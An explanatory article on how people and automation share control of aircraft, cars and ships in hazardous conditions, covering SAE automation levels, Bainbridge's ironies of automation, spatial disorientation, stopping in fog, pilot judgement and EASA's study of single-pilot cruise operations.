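# Piloting Automated and AI-Assisted Vehicles in Hazardous Conditions: Human Judgement and the Limits of Automation

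## How people and automation divide control

Vehicle automation uses machines to do some or all of the work of controlling an aircraft, road vehicle, ship or drone. The person responsible for controlling the vehicle, aboard or remotely, is its pilot, or its driver if it is a road vehicle. In most modern vehicles, the person and the automation share the work. How they divide it matters most in hazardous conditions, meaning weather, terrain, failures or bodily stresses that make the vehicle harder to control or the pilot less able to control it. Examples include fog, ice and a loss of cabin pressure, which forces an airline crew to make an emergency descent while depriving their brains of oxygen.

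In the oldest arrangement, a person controls the vehicle and automation helps. If a driver enters an icy bend too fast, electronic stability control briefly brakes single wheels to stop the car from spinning, while the driver keeps steering. On an airliner in cruise, the autopilot holds height and course while the pilots supervise it, ready to take over if it fails or encounters something it cannot handle. In a robotaxi, automation controls the car and nobody aboard can take over, although staff in a distant office may be able to advise it.

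A vehicle may move between these arrangements in one trip. In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues describe voyages in which a captain or a remote control centre runs the ship closely in heavy traffic and computers run it in quiet open water. Such plans need a competent person ready to take over at each change, and developers have sometimes left arranging this until last. During early trials in Norway, a small-scale version of the passenger ferry AutoFerry ran into the harbour after its positioning system dropped out. At the start of 2021, the project had still not settled who should operate the ferry or how anyone would intervene in an emergency.

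### Four functions

A pilot can give up one part of the work and keep another, so "Who is in control?" is often too coarse a question. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

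A ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan's work in the 1970s describes how people and computers can share decisions. At step 1 the computer offers no help, and at step 10 it acts without regard to the person. At step 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, while at step 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. The difference matters if a pilot is unconscious, because the computer would then carry out none of its suggestions at step 5 but all of them at step 6.

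An autopilot and a robotaxi come out very differently when the four functions are laid side by side.

| Function | Autopilot in cruise | Robotaxi on an ordinary trip |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Mostly automation: sensors measure height, speed, attitude and position. The crew also watch the weather. | Automation: sensors scan the road. |
| Analysing it | Shared: the autopilot computes how far the aircraft is off its set path. The crew interpret weather and faults. | Automation: software classifies objects and predicts their movement. |
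| Deciding | Mostly the crew: they choose the height, the route and any diversion. | Automation, apart from the passenger's choice of destination. |
| Acting | Automation: it moves the control surfaces. | Automation: it steers, brakes and accelerates. |

An autopilot can be almost fully automatic in its actions and still make very few choices. It will accurately fly the heading its pilot selects, even into a thunderstorm. In a robotaxi, the division of control can also change for a few seconds at a time. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object apparently too large to drive over. A remote worker briefly takes over the analysis, looking through the car's cameras and recognising the object as an empty bag. The worker then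 clears the car to proceed, but never takes over the steering.

The scale is good for recording who does what, but less useful for predicting how well they will do it. In a reply to another researcher's comments on such models, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often don't match real life.

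### Who must act when the system cannot?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Most of what matters for safety in these definitions depends on who must act when the system cannot.

At Levels 0 to 2 of driving automation, the driver is in charge. Level 0 has no sustained automation. At Level 1 a system controls either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at once. At Level 3 the automation does all the driving within certain limits, and a person, called the human fallback, must respond when it issues a takeover request, the signal to resume control. At Levels 4 and 5 the automation has to deal with its own failures, and anyone aboard is a passenger. Level 4 automation works only within set limits, while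 Level 5 has to work wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive.

Those limits are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. In practice, the domain's boundaries can be unclear. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines. Over a short stretch of worn paint, the system can rely on its map and the car ahead. If the lines stay missing for longer, it issues a takeover request. A narrow domain also makes a high level easier to reach. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The level numbers therefore describe how roles are divided, and a higher number does not mean a more capable machine.

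When an automated vehicle cannot continue a trip, it needs to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. A robotaxi with a failing computer might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. The definition also allows it to stop in its lane, which is dangerous in fog, though less so than continuing to drive blind. A legal commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous, and *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* proposes a hierarchy of such states to match different kinds of breakdown. The same paper explains that the concept is important because makers can limit a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, to the operational design domain only if the vehicle has a dependable way of never operating outside it.

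At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road. SAE International requires only that he or she be receptive, as people are to a fire alarm they were not listening for. After the takeover request, the automation keeps driving for at least several seconds. If nobody responds, the vehicle may have a backup that stops it in its lane, and some Level 3 systems can park the vehicle if there is a clear shoulder, but Level 3 does not guarantee a minimal risk condition. Even specialists can blur the division of duties. Hoem and colleagues' simplified table of the levels has the human monitoring "all time" at Level 3, although Level 3 removes that duty.

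Manufacturers assign these levels without measurement. A level describes what the design requires the user to do, but is not evidence that the user can do it. For example, under the standard, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user".

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that expectation is so often too high. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to automate as much of the operator's work as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones, chiefly taking over when the automation fails.

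Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent months watching a machine may perform more like a novice, and may not easily be able to tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades, because people quickly recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

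A person taking over from automation also needs to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually run plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this, and the problem is worse if they have lost track of the situation while supervising, which is known as being out of the loop. Because something has usually gone wrong by then, they need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but are likely to have neither. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest spending on training.

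In her five-page paper, she reasons from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own, so the paper cannot be used to estimate how much skill a given pilot loses or how fast. It does explain why the problem persists as automation improves. Pilots need to take over less often, so they get less practice for the takeovers that remain.

In *Three laws good* (2018), Cook, Simpson and colleagues, engineers at the defence company BAE Systems, later added cost as a reason. They described what they called residualization, in which designers automate the predictable cases and leave the difficult ones to the operator. Their example is steering software for a craft with several control surfaces. Software that assumes every surface works has only one configuration to verify, but if each of six surfaces may be working or failed, there are 64. Handing the failures to a human is the cheapest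 option, and it is often justified on the grounds that people used to steer the craft anyway. But those crews were larger and steered every day. Cook and colleagues also objected to measuring risk by hours of operation, because this makes the operator's share look tiny even though it consists almost entirely of emergencies.

Automation tends to reach its limits in hazardous conditions, such as when fog obscures a camera's view or ice blocks an airspeed probe, and those conditions persist when a person takes over. A driver whose car handles all the dry motorway miles still meets as many blizzards as before, but with less recent practice. Automation can also hide a developing problem. Bainbridge pointed out that a controller that keeps correcting for a fault will mask it until the corrections are no longer enough. An autopilot that holds an aircraft level while ice builds on the wings masks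 the effect of the ice, and the pilot may take over an aircraft that is already close to its limits.

Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, but a person or an automatic system has to stabilise some systems instead, and her example was an aircraft in the air. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said they should not build the system. With slower failures, manual responses can gain time if the operator practises them often in a realistic simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies.

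People are still needed. *The ironies of human factors (2025)* applies Bainbridge's idea to her own profession, which tends to treat human variability as a liability to control through training, procedures, design and automation. Few of those remedies would work if people did not adapt them as they went along. Cook and colleagues cite the Apollo 13 crew, who used their lunar lander as a lifeboat, and United Airlines Flight 232, which came down at Sioux City after its crew had lost most of their flight controls. They argue that even if software could improvise like that, verifying the ability would be difficult. Designers therefore keep a person in reserve for situations in which nobody can guarantee the outcome.

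### What makes a pilot's capacity adequate

Whether a human pilot is good enough for hazardous conditions depends on what the situation demands and what the pilot can do at that moment. The pilot's capacity is adequate when it meets all of the situation's demands for time, perception, strength and decisions. Meeting only some of them is not enough, because strength, for example, does not make up for being unable to see.

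Traffic researchers use a model with the same structure, in which drivers keep control as long as their capability exceeds the demands of the task. van Lint and Calvert (2018), in *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation*, applied it to distracted drivers, who face the same road with less capacity to handle it. Even in attentive drivers, more information reaches the senses than they can consciously process, as *Human Capacity for Vehicle Guidance* explains. They have to select what to attend to, and a poor selection can lead to error.

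Time is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a lorry has stalled in fog and drivers can see 60 metres. A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 31 metres a second, so its driver has two seconds between first seeing the lorry and hitting it. At 50 kilometres an hour, the driver has more than four seconds and can probably stop on a dry road. The same driver in the same fog therefore has adequate capacity only at the lower speed. When automation hands back control, the takeover time must fit within the time budget. Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget runs from the request until the automation stops controlling the vehicle or the vehicle reaches the hazard. The first input must also be a good one and come early enough to work.

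Better design can make an aircraft manageable without any change in the pilot's abilities. In *Safety behaviours* (2019), CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, traces the pilot's checklist to the crash of a prototype bomber, the Boeing Model 299, on 30 October 1935. Two experienced test pilots took off without releasing the lock that held the control surfaces still on the ground. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing both of them. A newspaper called it too much plane for one man to fly. Boeing responded with written checklists for take-off, flight, landing and after landing, and ordinary crews could then manage the aircraft because they no longer had to remember every step.

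SAE International lists white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice among the conditions that a driver may be unable to manage. Even a Level 5 car would pull over and wait for them to clear. A car that stops in time doesn't have to be driven through the storm, but an aircraft caught in the same storm has to keep flying, so its pilot or automation must be able to control it until it lands.

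## What a human pilot can and cannot do in hazardous conditions

Much of a pilot's capacity can be measured. Engineers time reactions, physiologists spin volunteers in centrifuges, and researchers can now use flight recorder data to time real recoveries. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, searched five years of data covering 30 million flights and narrowed it to 16,000 records of stalls and of aircraft that came too close together. It then timed each recovery and each of its components. Designers can use such figures to compare the time a task allows with the time pilots take. Some of the limits revealed by these kinds of measurements apply to every healthy pilot, however skilled.

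### Flying without a horizon

People judge which way is up from their eyes, their inner ears and the pressure on their skin and muscles. In clear weather, seeing the horizon corrects errors from the other senses. In cloud or on a dark night, a pilot who cannot see the horizon may suffer spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position, attitude or motion.

Each inner ear has three semicircular canals, fluid-filled loops that detect rotation. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends a membrane, which triggers nerve signals. The ear also has otolith organs, which detect acceleration in a straight line. *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* (Kim and Kirollos, 2026) traces many of pilots' illusions to two weaknesses in this system. The canals do not register steady motion and the otoliths cannot distinguish acceleration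 from gravity, and both weaknesses are involved in the "graveyard spiral."

1. In cloud, the aircraft begins to bank to the left, perhaps too gradually for the canals to detect.
2. The turn becomes steady. The fluid catches up with the canals, the membrane straightens, and any feeling of turning fades.
3. In a balanced turn, gravity and the turning acceleration combine into a force that points straight through the cabin floor. The otoliths therefore register "upright", and the pilot feels level.
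4. A banked wing supports less of the aircraft's weight, so the aircraft descends. The pilot notices the loss of height and pulls back on the controls, which tightens the turn.
5. If the pilot does level the wings, the fluid keeps moving for a while and creates a sensation of turning right. A pilot who trusts that sensation rolls back to the left.

Kim and Kirollos compare surveys of four air forces, in which between 32% and 48% of aircrew had experienced a graveyard spiral and between 41% and 92% had experienced "the leans", a false sense of bank. Forward acceleration produces a false feeling that the nose is rising, which tempts the pilot to push it down. According to *Orientation and disorientation in aviation*, such sensations occur on every flight, whether or not the pilot notices them. A disoriented pilot may feel confused and know that something is wrong, or may feel that everything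 is normal until suddenly discovering that the aircraft is in the wrong attitude.

The remedy is to ignore the sensation and fly by the attitude indicator, an instrument that displays an artificial horizon. This is hard to do. In *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues (2020) asked 18 airline pilots to roll a simulator to wings level using only this instrument. In some runs, the simulator first tilted them in the opposite direction to the tilt the instrument would show. This false cue made the pilots more likely to respond wrongly to the instrument, even though it was working correctly.

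Light aircraft accidents involving spatial disorientation are usually fatal. *Spatial disorientation* (Wood, 2025) reports on a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study of 367 fatal accidents in general aviation, which is civil flying other than by airlines. From 2003 to 2021, 94% of general aviation accidents involving disorientation were fatal, compared with 19% of all general aviation accidents. Pilots with under 500 hours of experience were more likely to be involved. According to *Researching spatial disorientation* (General Aviation News, 2025), the FAA counted 782 deaths in disorientation accidents over those years and attributes about 10% of all aircraft accidents to disorientation. The 10% figure looks too high. Kim and Kirollos attribute 7.4% of *fatal* accidents in the US database for the same years to disorientation, and its share of all accidents must be lower because disorientation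 accidents are much more likely to be fatal than other accidents.

Professional crews are also vulnerable to disorientation. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by Newman and Rupert of 94 disorientation accidents in transport aircraft. Half ended in an uncontrolled descent, and those accidents killed 2,128 people. In military flying, *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* attributes 20% to 38% of fatal accidents worldwide to disorientation. National figures range from about 4% of serious accidents in the French air force to 56% in the Greek air force, probably partly because investigators classify accidents differently. Investigators cannot interview a pilot who died, and *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation* warns that labels such as "loss of control" can conceal the cause.

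Training has not solved the problem of spatial disorientation. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* reports no downward trend in accident rates over four decades, although Kim and Kirollos cite one decline, among US military helicopters between 2003 and 2011. An autopilot that holds the wings level with gyroscopes does not rely on an inner ear, which can mislead a human pilot, so it is better suited than a person to this part of flying as long as its sensors work.

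### Losing consciousness, losing attention

Fighter pilots can also lose consciousness in a tight turn. At 9 G, which Kim and Kirollos give as the limit of an F-35 fighter, the body and the blood in it weigh nine times as much as they do at 1 G, their normal weight. The brain is about 30 centimetres above the heart, and lifting blood that far takes about 23 millimetres of mercury of pressure at 1 G and proportionally more at higher G. If the heart pumps at an average of 100 millimetres of mercury, a turn of a little over 4 G leaves no blood pressure at the brain.

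Pilots can withstand much higher acceleration for short periods by tensing their muscles and wearing suits that squeeze the legs and abdomen. If they tense too late or too weakly, their vision dims before they pass out, though they may get no visual warning when the acceleration builds quickly. In centrifuge tests, people typically stay unconscious for about 12 seconds and remain confused for about another 12. An aircraft diving at 250 metres a second would travel 6 kilometres in those 24 seconds. Some fighters therefore have a system that pulls up automatically before they hit the ground. Oxygen loss or sudden illness can also make pilots lose consciousness in slower aircraft.

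A fully conscious pilot can still run short of attention. Under heavy load, people concentrate on fewer things, usually the ones that seem most urgent. This helps only if what they ignore is trivial. In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while they dealt with a landing gear problem and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. The fuel gauges were in front of them throughout, but the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people aboard.

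Making information easier to see only partly helps. In a simulation of flight into deteriorating weather, 93 private pilots used displays designed to make changes in airport weather reports stand out. They detected 52% of the changes with one design and 62% with another.

### Stopping in fog

On the road, an equation can show how much a driver's limits matter. Suppose again that a lorry has stalled in fog and the driver can see 60 metres. The distance a car needs to stop is

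d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes go on, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Setting d to 60 metres and solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in time. The table compares a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds with a machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds.

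| Road surface | Friction (μ) | Driver, 1.5 s | Machine, 0.3 s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 73 km/h | 96 km/h | 23 km/h |
| Wet | 0.4 | 60 km/h | 74 km/h | 14 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 34 km/h | 38 km/h | 4 km/h |

A machine's faster reactions help least on ice, where braking takes up most of the stopping distance. A driver who stops in 60 metres from 73 kilometres an hour on a dry road covers about half that distance before touching the brakes, so a quicker reaction shortens the stop considerably. A driver who stops in the same distance from 34 kilometres an hour on ice travels 14 metres while reacting and 46 while braking. Even a machine that reacted instantly could stop within 60 metres on ice from no more than 39 kilometres an hour.

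If both vehicles enter the icy fog at 50 kilometres an hour, both hit the lorry, the driver at about 39 kilometres an hour and the machine at about 33. Seeing further would help much more than reacting faster. If radar detected the lorry at 120 metres, the machine could stop on ice from 54 kilometres an hour. The equation assumes a level road, a stationary obstacle and a known friction value, but nobody knows the friction of a patchily frozen road in advance. For both driver and machine, the most important choice is how fast to go, or whether to set out, and it comes before the lorry is visible.

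### What judgement adds

Much of a pilot's routine work requires judgement, as does choosing a speed on a road when you don't know how slippery it is. PARC/CAST (2013), a joint working group of US regulators, industry and researchers, studied how airline crews use automated flight decks. It used records from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights worldwide. It also reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 incident reports, and interviewed airlines and manufacturers.

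The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights and adverse weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned and entered it into the flight computer. A "threat" is anything that complicates a flight and might reduce its safety margins, so the 20% figure is not the share of flights that had an emergency. The weather category includes both thunderstorms and poor visibility and does not grade their severity.

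Most faults have a checklist, but judgement matters more when there isn't one or when the evidence conflicts. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth pitched up because its software had accepted data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The displays indicated that the aircraft was close to flying both too slowly and too fast, and the manuals gave no specific guidance, so the crew had to work out which indications to disbelieve. In 2009, after birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, the captain decided to land on the Hudson River rather than try to reach an airport. US investigators concluded that this decision gave the best chance of a survivable accident.

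Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, examined 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. They found that pilots recognised when a checklist did not fit the circumstances and worked out solutions to new problems by trial and error, neither of which a fixed procedure can do for them. The researchers selected these cases for their good outcomes, so the cases cannot show how often improvisation works. They also looked at similar failures that ended worse, including TransAsia Airways Flight 235 in 2015. One of the plane's two engines lost power, the captain shut down the working one, and 43 people died.

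They expected that human pilots would be needed for the foreseeable future to handle hidden faults and unforeseen combinations of failures. AI has improved quickly since 2023, so this is better read as a judgement about the flight-deck technology of the time than as a permanent limit on machines.

Pilots can also refuse to continue. *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024) describes a NASA simulator study of 12 airline crews. In one scenario, crews approached Charlotte, North Carolina, as storms developed. They heard other aircraft turning aside and a controller reporting a microburst, a violent downdraught, while a flight attendant called about a passenger barricaded in the lavatory. The next day, crews watched a video of their flight and explained their thinking minute by minute. One captain had given a thumbs-down on hearing the airport weather,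 which his first officer took to mean they would not fly into it. The captain put off the cabin problem until they had a plan to avoid the storm.

Analysts judged that 33 of 100 statements from one crew described thinking that an observer could not readily have seen, and that 20 described useful actions that formal training did not directly cover. The statements come from only one crew, explaining itself afterwards, but they give some idea of what a designer would need to know before replacing the crew.

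### Why accident counts hide successes

Accident records show very little of what pilots do to prevent accidents. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) compare the problem to one that the statistician Abraham Wald faced in the Second World War. Analysts plotted the bullet holes on bombers that had returned and proposed adding armour where the holes clustered. Wald recommended armouring the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident investigators have the opposite gap in their data, because they study the flights that failed and rarely see the ones that a pilot saved.

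Accident statistics can lead to bad inferences about pilots because they leave out the accidents pilots prevent. Analysts have implicated human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and in 2016 Uber, then planning an air taxi service, cited pilots' role in fatal crashes to argue for full autonomy as quickly as possible. If pilots contribute to eight out of ten accidents but prevent a hundred others, removing them would avoid eight accidents and allow a hundred, unless their replacement could also prevent those.

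*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) roughly estimates how often pilots manage malfunctions for each accident to which human error contributes. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots managed malfunctions on 20% of the other flights, as PARC/CAST's figure suggests, they did so on about 48.8 million flights, or about 157,000 for every accident to which human error contributed.

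NASA researchers presented the calculation as a thought experiment in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union that campaigns against smaller crews. It does not count accidents averted. Many of the malfunctions were presumably minor, and automation might have handled some of them. The ratio is more useful as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 of those interventions prevented an accident, pilots prevented more accidents than their errors helped to cause. That seems very likely, but nobody has measured the proportion. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, noted that little or no quantitative data existed on how many accidents crews avert.

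Pilots regard adapting to small disturbances as part of the job and don't report it, so Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues looked for traces of it in flight recordings. They found flights in which the pilot had slowed down or reduced the rate of descent early enough to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. They also cite an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% fully followed the published heights and tracks. It isn't clear from the recordings why the rest deviated, and some may have had to do so to avoid storms.

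In *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations*, Billman, Hobbs and colleagues surveyed 90 airline pilots about their most recent flight. About 21% said that something, such as a late runway change, had made it more than a textbook flight and required deeper thought than following procedures. This figure is close to PARC/CAST's 20%, but the two measure different things. The researchers cautioned that pilots may give flattering answers, and that people who adapt well allow bad designs and procedures to persist.

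### Continuing into bad weather

The same pilots often continue approaches they should abandon. Airlines set limits on speed, height and rate of descent for the last part of an approach, and a crew outside them should normally abandon the landing and go around. In PARC/CAST's observational data, crews went around in only 3% of these unstabilised approaches, and most of the rest ended in a completely normal landing.

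Continuing nearly always works, which makes it harder to stop the next time. Going around is also difficult for a crew that seldom does it. In 98% of the go-arounds, the crew exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Go-arounds and missed approaches also account for 21% of the disorientation accidents in Newman and Rupert's study, more than approach and landing combined. Despite these risks, declining to land is usually the right decision in such cases.

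Private pilots face a harsher version of this choice. Pilots flying by visual rules must stay clear of cloud, and many have little practice flying by instruments. If the cloud lowers gradually, each further mile looks only slightly worse than the last. Wood lists visual flights that continue into such conditions among the reasons for the high death toll from disorientation. About 70% of US general aviation accidents in 2022 were pilot-related, and weather accidents remained highly lethal, according to AVweb's *AOPA's Annual Safety Report Shows Rise In Accidents, Decline In Fatalities*.

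Researchers have two main explanations for why pilots continue into worsening weather. Pilots may not realise how bad the weather has become, or they may read it correctly but underestimate the danger. Training in recognising cloud and visibility should help with the first problem but does little for the second, which better equipment can make worse. The FAA advises pilots to use downloaded weather images to avoid a stormy area altogether. Some pilots consider the images good enough for finding a way between storm cells, and having a display in the cockpit can make the storms seem less risky. Air Facts Journal's *Why are spatial disorientation accidents on the rise?* (2025) reports that disorientation accidents in general aviation have not declined since 2003, despite the spread of better cockpit technology.

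Alexander, Herbert and Kelly warned safety engineers about this kind of optimism in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*. They observed that people are as often "unreasonably glorified" as "unfairly maligned", and objected to assuming that the operator will prevent every hazard. For example, an operator might fly into a storm instead of turning back.

Pilots' decisions can improve. Among US airlines, mishaps involving flawed pilot decisions fell from 6.2 per 10 million flights in 1983–1987 to 1.8 in 1998–2002, according to Scientific American's *Cleared for Takeoff*. Those involving mishandled wind or runway conditions fell from 2.5 to 0.54. Airline crews work with written weather limits, a dispatcher on the ground and a second pilot who can object, whereas a private pilot may have to decide alone while passengers wait to get home.

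## Whether one pilot is enough

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, with both on duty for take-off and landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot in the cockpit for the whole flight.

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, to lead a study of both ideas, and published the main results in June 2025. The study tested whether the sleeping-pilot plan would be at least as safe as the arrangement it would replace. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that this equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is the contractors' view, which EASA has not adopted.

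Airline pilots already spend some time alone at the controls. Under European guidance, one of the two pilots may take a "controlled rest" in the cockpit seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The manufacturers' plan would extend the time alone to up to two and a half hours.

### Comparing one pilot with two

Zon and Roelen started from a description of how two-pilot crews coordinate a flight, control the aircraft, manage its path and deal with contingencies. They then considered what would change if one pilot were asleep in each of 25 scenarios, from a routine handover to an engine failure or a hijacking. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They did not calculate an accident rate for flying with one pilot awake or with two.

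In many of the scenarios, the main loss was cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's actions and decisions. A lone pilot can only check their own, and someone who has misunderstood a situation may well misunderstand it again. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Zon and Roelen found no technical or procedural substitute for the rest. Cross-checking by people also fails sometimes. The captain of TransAsia Flight 235 shut down the working engine even though another pilot was in the cockpit.

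### Fifteen seconds to put on a mask

If an airliner suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the people aboard typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness before lack of oxygen stops them from acting sensibly. Both pilots must put on masks immediately, but the resting pilot must first wake up and understand the alarm. Zon and Roelen considered it unclear whether a half-awake person could do all this in 15 seconds. In *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (2024), Roelen, Simons and colleagues concluded that the resting pilot would have to sleep in the mask or be able to put it on as soon as the alarm sounded.

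Some aircraft can begin an emergency descent automatically if the cabin loses pressure. At 6,000 feet a minute, descending from 35,000 to 10,000 feet takes about four minutes, and a resting pilot who had missed the mask would be unconscious for much of that time and unable to act as backup. If the pilot at the controls had also failed to put on a mask, nobody would be flying. Two pilots awake side by side can each see whether the other is wearing a mask, but this is no guarantee, since lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots in the Helios Airways accident of 2005.

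### Waking up

People who have just woken are often groggy and think less clearly than usual, an effect researchers call sleep inertia. Earlier studies found that it can last up to 35 minutes, so a sleeping pilot is a poor backup for any emergency that develops faster than that.

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, measured the effect of sleep inertia on five two-pilot crews in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 6:30 a.m., the first officer, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity, settled down to sleep in the cockpit seat, and the captain flew on alone.

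Two of the crews completed the planned two and a half hours. An engine fire broke out 40 minutes later, when the first officer had been awake for about an hour. Air traffic control told the other three captains after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so they had to wake their first officers. The engine fire broke out about four minutes after the first officers woke. The researchers timed how long each crew took to deal with the fire.

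| Average time from the start of the fire | First officer just woken (3 crews) | First officer awake for an hour (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the fire button | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| Releasing the first extinguisher | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Releasing the second extinguisher | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
| Clearing the fire warning | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent actions. Clearing the warning is not urgent, and most of the difference in clearing time comes from one crew that took 11 minutes.

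This is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. One of the three newly woken first officers did not feel fit to act, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. That crew's times therefore don't measure how well a groggy pilot can help. Sleep inertia also tends to affect accuracy more than speed. The first officers whose sleep the researchers could measure had woken from light sleep in the morning, and the effects would probably be worse after waking from deep sleep or in the middle of the night. The researchers had wanted ten crews to fly both versions, but ten months of recruiting produced only five, too few for any statistical test. They did not pay the pilots, and they suspected that the politics of the subject also put people off.

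The captains who stayed awake were as much of a concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. One suggested that in an emergency, a bored and exhausted pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than a colleague who had just woken up. These captains had slept very little and were not allowed coffee. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so it isn't possible to separate the effect of flying alone from that of too little sleep.

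A lone pilot has to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours, on average, between toilet visits. A pilot who cannot wait may have to leave the aircraft to a colleague who is still groggy.

### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

If the pilot at the controls collapses, someone or something has to notice and wake the other pilot. Complete collapse is rare; Roelen and colleagues cite up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. Partial incapacitation is probably more common, but airlines do not record it systematically. A pilot may be dizzy, feverish or preoccupied with a personal crisis and still talk normally.

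A survey of pilots through European airlines and unions in late 2023 received 6,300 usable responses. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a specific kind of incapacitation or impairment, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% stomach and bowel infections. Many had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so more than once.

On average, respondents said they had taken over from a totally incapacitated colleague 0.05 times per year of flying, or once in 20 years. They flew about 500 hours a year, so the rate is around 100 cases per million flight hours, more than 200 times the medical rate. Some of the gap must come from the survey, because a few pilots gave extreme answers that raised the average, and pilots who were worried about the subject may have been more likely to respond. The rest is probably because many pilots counted a sleeping colleague as incapacitated. That definition is more useful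 for this proposal, since a sleeping pilot cannot respond to a warning any more than an ill one can.

In a 1971 simulator study, pilots feigned subtle incapacitation, and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen adopted this average as the standard that a replacement for the second pilot would have to match. The standard is demanding because a colleague can pick up many different signs. Pilots in the survey had noticed closed eyes, odd actions, pale skin and sweating, and a pilot who suspects a problem can also ask a question and judge the answer.

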